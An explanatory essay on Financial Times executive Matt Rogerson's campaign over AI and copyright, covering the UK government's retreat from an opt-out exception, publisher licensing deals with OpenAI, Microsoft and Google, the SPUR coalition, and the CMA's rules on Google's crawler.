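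He was right about where AlphaFold's data came from, and he was careful not to say AGI was impossible. But his description of the technology's limits looks weak in hindsight. Language models do work by calculating probabilities, but we can infer little from that about what they can achieve. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction.

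Rogerson had contrasted narrow scientific systems, trained on public data, with general-purpose models that fetched other people's work from the internet. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, UA.News reported in November 2026. Because general-purpose models now do some of the science, he can no longer separate the medical benefits from the web scraping so easily.

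His point about news archives holds in a weaker form. Neither result shows whether a model needed old newspaper articles to do mathematics or design proteins, because OpenAI didn't test leaving them out of the training data. If the FT's archive does help, AI companies would have a reason to value it, and publishers could fairly ask to be paid. The size of the benefit to medicine doesn't determine who should bear the cost.

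### What the government did

The consultation showed little support for the government's plan. Most respondents wanted AI companies to pay for training data, and very few supported a new exception, according to a progress statement that ministers published in December 2025. People with something to lose are more likely to respond, so the results show how strongly the creative industries felt, but not what the wider public thought.

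On 13 January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government was having "a genuine reset moment". Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said it had been a mistake to start with a preferred option, and that ministers had no workable opt-out to propose. Their evidence is in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026).

Oliver Ilott, a senior official, explained why opting out had proved so difficult. If a blogger's review quotes a paragraph from a novel whose author has opted out, nothing in the blog's code marks that paragraph as off limits to crawlers. Making it very easy to opt out could also defeat the policy's purpose, because everyone might do it and leave developers with nothing to train on. Kendall added that many AI companies, large and small, had disliked the plan too.

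The Lords committee published its report on 6 March 2026, and the government published its own on 18 March. The government no longer preferred an opt-out. Ministers had found support among the creative industries for more transparency but disagreement about how it should work, and they decided to do more work before choosing a long-term approach. They announced a review of how creators can control the use of their work online, including best practice on disclosing training data.

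Publishers continued their campaign in June by backing a law against deceptive AI scraping, following a similar attempt in New York state (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*). In August Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, was still calling for protection for musicians in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026).

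On 27 August 2026, the government restated its position in reply to a petition for compulsory disclosure (Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*). It said it was still considering whether the state should have any role in transparency, and would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable and supported the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy.

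By October it wasn't clear which minister and department led on AI and copyright. The government had reorganised its departments, and the business department had answered the petition. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who had chaired Rogerson's half of the February 2025 hearing, wrote to the creative industries minister on 13 October to ask who was now responsible. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the review of creators' control would appear, and noted that the government had yet to say what regulation it intended.

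Britain has for now kept its existing copyright law, as Rogerson asked MPs to do, but has not added the transparency rules he wanted. His evidence was part of a much larger campaign by musicians, authors, publishers and peers, and ministers have not publicly credited him with changing their minds.

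## How does he think AI companies should pay for journalism?

Rogerson wants AI companies or their customers to pay for the current articles used in answers, as well as the archives used for training. Some companies have started paying. Britain's competition regulator has given publishers more say over how Google uses their work, but it hasn't made Google pay for it.

### Why he puts inference first

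An AI answer drawn from this morning's FT can leave the reader with no reason to visit the paper. Rogerson told MPs in February 2025 that every publisher he spoke to was worried about this, according to the House of Commons transcript. The FT was also worried because it sells information to businesses. He said new AI products could search the web and write long research reports, which might replace services that companies buy from the FT.

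He blamed the search engines in particular. A publisher has to let Google and Microsoft copy its pages, or it won't appear in their search results. Rogerson objected to the sale of search indexes partly because website owners hadn't known about it. When publishers asked who the customers were, they got no answer.

In the earlier example of the Bank of England rate cut, a pension fund analyst asks an AI assistant why the Bank acted and what might happen next. The assistant finds an FT article through a search company and condenses it into three paragraphs. The fund pays the assistant's developer and the developer pays the search company, but the FT gets nothing unless it has its own contract with one of them.

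The assistant may not need the FT, though. The Bank publishes its decisions and its reasons, so the assistant can get the basic facts there for free. Copyright protects an article's wording but not the facts in it. The FT has the most to sell when its reporters have discovered something or explained a decision better than the official documents do.

Some evidence supports Rogerson's claim about the indexes, at least for Google. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers the use of publishers' search content in Google's AI products outside search, including a service for developers called the Vertex AI API. DMG Media, the Daily Mail's publisher, asked the regulator to stop Google making money from publishers' content through its search API, which lets other companies' software use Google's search. DMG has the same commercial interest as the FT, and neither document shows how much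 Google earns this way.

His figures on scraping bots are harder to check. The transcript gives their source as "MESA.AI", but he probably meant Miso.ai. He also told the MPs that "we know that they are working with AI companies", which seems to conflict with his complaint that publishers didn't know who the bots worked for.

Later estimates also suggest that scraping is widespread. Tobitt cites a report in which Fastly, a cloud network, found that bots made up 49% of website traffic and that 99% of bot traffic was unwanted or unverifiable. Unverifiable traffic could include a lot besides bots copying journalism. She also cites a consultant who suggested that independent scrapers and data brokers make up a $1 billion industry.

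### Who would pay the FT?

OpenAI already pays the FT under a 2024 agreement that covers both training and ChatGPT's answers, according to *OpenAI Licenses News Archives*. The sum is undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether the FT earns more when people ask more questions. Rogerson told Digiday in January 2026 that the data OpenAI shared with the FT had been useful, but that Google still showed publishers too little about how their work performed in search.

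He was also enthusiastic about selling licences directly to companies. The pension fund could run a private AI system and pay the FT to use its articles in it. The FT, The Economist and the Associated Press all offer something like this, though Digiday described the revenue as at an early stage. In April 2026 the FT hosted a discussion between buyers and sellers of such licences. Jinfo's *Licensing the future* (2026) reported that one participant said of the market, "we haven't worked it out".

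Another idea, "bring your own licence", comes from the software industry. An FT subscriber would connect their subscription to an AI assistant of their choice, which could then use articles behind the paywall. Rogerson had discussed this with ministers. He hoped people would come to judge models on their "inherent capabilities" and not on "how much they can steal".

Under this arrangement the AI company doesn't have to pay the FT anything, because the reader has already paid. That suits the FT, which has more than a million paying readers, according to its response to the CMA. It would do much less for a free news site that depends on people seeing its advertisements.

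Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace comes closest to what Rogerson had asked MPs for. Publishers set their terms, and AI developers pay according to how much content they use. The marketplace launched in February 2026 with partners including the Associated Press, Condé Nast and USA Today, according to Law What's Next. In the rate-cut example, the assistant's developer would pay the FT through the marketplace if both had joined.

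Rogerson had already called Microsoft's plans "a big line in the sand". But a publisher that dislikes having a platform between it and its readers might be wary of selling its journalism through one. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices and intermediaries' cuts now becoming normal will be hard to change later.

The FT's chief executive, Jon Slade, announced an AI deal with Google in February 2026. *FT signs AI deal with Google* (Roush, 2026) describes it as one of a group of agreements believed to involve cash payments. It's unclear whether the deal covers the sale of search data to AI developers.

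### SPUR and the effort to stop free copying

On 26 February 2026 the FT, the BBC, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, or SPUR. *BBC, FT Want To Strike Licensing Deals With AI Developers* (Lennox, 2026) reported that the coalition wanted to establish licensing frameworks for AI developers. SPUR is trying to agree technical standards and common terms, so that a developer doesn't have to start from scratch with each publisher. It doesn't sell licences for its members or set their prices.

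Its founders are considering several ways to charge, including "pay-per-crawl" and "pay-per-inference". Suppose a crawler copies an FT article once and an assistant then uses it in 100,000 answers. The FT would earn one fee under pay-per-crawl and 100,000 much smaller fees under pay-per-inference. To charge per inference, though, it would have to trust the AI company's count of those answers or find a way to audit it.

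David Buttle, Rogerson's predecessor at the FT, is now a project lead at SPUR. Speaking for himself, he argued in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options* that publishers should protect their work far better, as the music industry does. SPUR's founders all sell news, so their standards will achieve little unless AI developers adopt them.

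Developers also have less reason to buy a licence if they can get the same article from a scraper. Rogerson told Digiday that publishers had spent two years closing gaps in their websites' security, but that there was still no "big enough stick" to stop people hiring scraping firms to get behind paywalls.

Some publishers have tried to impose penalties themselves. By June 2026, 31 British websites had added terms that ban AI companies from copying and reusing their articles, and that typically charge £500 for each article taken without permission. A publisher could start a small claim for about £50, according to Ponsford's *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (2026). The idea depends on a court accepting that a company agrees to a contract when its bot opens a web page, which is far from certain.

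Publishers are also backing the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill, which aims to stop bot operators hiding who they are and what their bots are for. Tobitt thought it unlikely to become law without government support. New York's version would let a news organisation get a subpoena to identify the operator of a stealth crawler. This would help with Rogerson's complaint that publishers don't know who is taking their work. The New York bill had passed both houses of the state legislature by late June and needed the governor's signature.

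### Google's crawler and the regulators

Rogerson also sees AI as a competition problem. He told MPs that the worst outcome would be for three to five very large foreign companies to dominate the technology and build it into public services, because they would then have the government "over a barrel with cost". Later in the session he said there was "no technological moat" to stop a newcomer building a better model. If so, the government could switch to a cheaper supplier. His warning is more convincing where a company's power comes from something a newcomer can't easily copy, such as Google's search engine.

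Google used the same crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for search and for AI answers. In January 2026 a publisher could use the Google-Extended setting to refuse some AI uses, but its articles could still appear in AI answers within search. To keep them out, it would have had to block Googlebot, which would also have removed it from ordinary search results. Few newspapers could withstand that loss, while most could block an AI start-up's crawler without losing much.

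Rogerson told Digiday it was "absolutely essential" that publishers could opt out of each use separately. He said the CMA was considering splitting Google's crawler in two, but he didn't insist on it. The FT's written response similarly asked for separate controls over grounding, training and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), and for structural changes if those controls failed.

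The CMA designated Google under the 2024 competition Act on 10 October 2025, for its general search services. The CMA imposed its first conduct requirement on 3 June 2026. Google must let publishers withhold their work from all three AI uses, and must not punish them for it in ordinary search results. Publishers can withhold whole sections of a site or single pages from AI answers in search. Google must also credit sources clearly and give publishers figures on how people respond to their work in AI answers.

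The FT got only part of what it wanted. The CMA included fine-tuning in the opt-out but didn't require a separate opt-out for each use. Google had argued that if publishers had separate opt-outs, they would allow grounding for the traffic but refuse the training that makes AI products possible. The CMA also rejected separate crawlers, which it thought could work equally well but would cost significantly more. Despite the FT's objections, it will let Google use open-source datasets that contain articles from publishers that have opted out.

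The FT also asked for a ban on Google selling publishers' data to third parties, but the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) doesn't list this among Google's obligations. The FT thought even six months was too long to wait for the changes, but the CMA gave Google nine months, until early March 2027.

The new controls should improve publishers' bargaining position, but publishers could lose traffic by using them. Google began testing an opt-out switch in June, and according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, sites that use the switch will get no traffic from its AI search features. The more people rely on those features, the more traffic a publisher loses by opting out. Some respondents told the CMA that publishers might not feel able to opt out, and urged it to work faster on fair payment. The CMA has promised further measures on "a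 fair exchange of value" if needed. Slade told Press Gazette that greater control "must be a good thing" but that he wanted to see how the changes worked in practice.

The CMA has since imposed two more requirements on Google, on fair ranking and data portability, as Steptoe's *The tiger awakes* records. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank results by objective criteria, including in AI features. In late October the CMA was still analysing responses to a proposal on user choice, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026).

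In 2025, the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for generative AI. Rogerson said the issue there was whether Google should be able to scrape a page once and use it for several purposes. An antitrust investigation is meant to establish whether a company has broken competition law, whereas the CMA can set rules for Google without finding any wrongdoing.

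Google complained, accurately, that the CMA's rules in Britain could restrict it more than its AI rivals. A publisher that opts out of Google's AI answers gets no new protection from the other companies that scrape it. Rogerson would need changes to copyright law or its enforcement to deal with those companies.

### The argument over human learners

In early 2026 the consultancy Public First published a pamphlet calling for a broad copyright exception for commercial data mining. It also argued that enforcing copyright at inference would be extreme, and that British businesses would get less useful AI services than competitors in more permissive countries. Law What's Next says the pamphlet prompted an outburst from Rogerson on LinkedIn and then its interview with him in March.

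Rogerson replied that AI companies and their trade bodies were the ones taking "an extreme position", as people do in negotiations. He said their comparison of AI models to human learners "moderately enrages" him. He objected that machines copy at enormous scale and speed, for profit.

Scale does matter, because someone who reads the FT every day can't answer questions for millions of people at once. But scale doesn't show that the law should treat human and machine learning differently, because people also learn for profit and Parliament could decide to allow machine learning on any scale. Rogerson's case is simpler for inference, because an assistant that fetches a particular article to answer a question is using that article as a source, whatever one thinks about how models learn.

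He also rejected the idea that payment was impractical, pointing to Microsoft's marketplace and the FT's own paid feed. These examples show that AI companies can pay for news, but they don't refute Public First's point about usefulness, since an assistant that needs permission for every source will sometimes have to leave out the best one.

Rogerson pointed to work by the Allen Institute in the United States as a way to reduce dependence on the large companies. He said the work had funding from the American government and Nvidia. Institutions can run the institute's model on their own computers and inspect its training data. This would help with his worry about public services, but it wouldn't necessarily help publishers, because a developer can be open about its training data without having paid for it.

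### The "slop spiral"

The interview also covered what might happen if nobody pays for journalism. Publishers would produce less of it, and AI systems would have fewer reliable sources to learn from and consult. They would rely more on "slop", meaning poor AI-generated text, and their answers would get worse. Rogerson suggested that secure supplies of news could become a national security issue.

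The hosts end their summary with a "dark world" in which information depends on the "alignment" of a particular model (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the commercial interests of the people running it. This is the hosts' wording, and Rogerson may have put it differently. The concern is reasonable either way, because if most people get their news from a few assistants and have few independent reports to compare them with, a bias in one of them would be harder to notice.

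The spiral isn't inevitable. AI companies need fresh reporting, so they have a reason to pay for it before it disappears, and some now do. But each company would gain if its competitors paid and it used the reporting for free. Better models don't remove the problem, because a model can't determine what happened at a private meeting if nobody has reported it.

### Can licensing work for everyone else?

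Critics argue that licensing can't supply enough training data. Times Higher Education's *The UK's copyright laws will hobble its AI ambitions* calls licensing on the scale needed "clearly an impossible task". Proskauer's *The UK's Copyright Report* (2026) says the government's March report left open how developers could lawfully gather training data at scale.

The objection is weaker for grounding, because an assistant uses only a few pages for each answer and its operator can record which ones. A marketplace can then divide the money without tracing how an article from 2014 affected a model's training. This is a good practical reason for Rogerson to concentrate on inference. A developer would still need agreements with enough publishers to cover most subjects.

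Small publishers may gain little from those agreements. The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026) quotes Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, as saying that the market for training licences was largely limited to high-profile news sources and companies that could assemble large collections. Sajeeda Merali, who represents magazine publishers, told MPs that ten of the biggest publishers probably had 85% of the content. An AI company could therefore choose to sign with only those ten.

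Merali wanted voluntary collective licensing for the rest, and Rogerson agreed that it would be especially good for smaller publishers. Britain already has such schemes for schools and businesses. Merali said one had paid publishers more than £43 million over the previous year. A similar scheme for AI could license a local newspaper's articles along with thousands of others, but the paper's share might not cover one reporter's salary.
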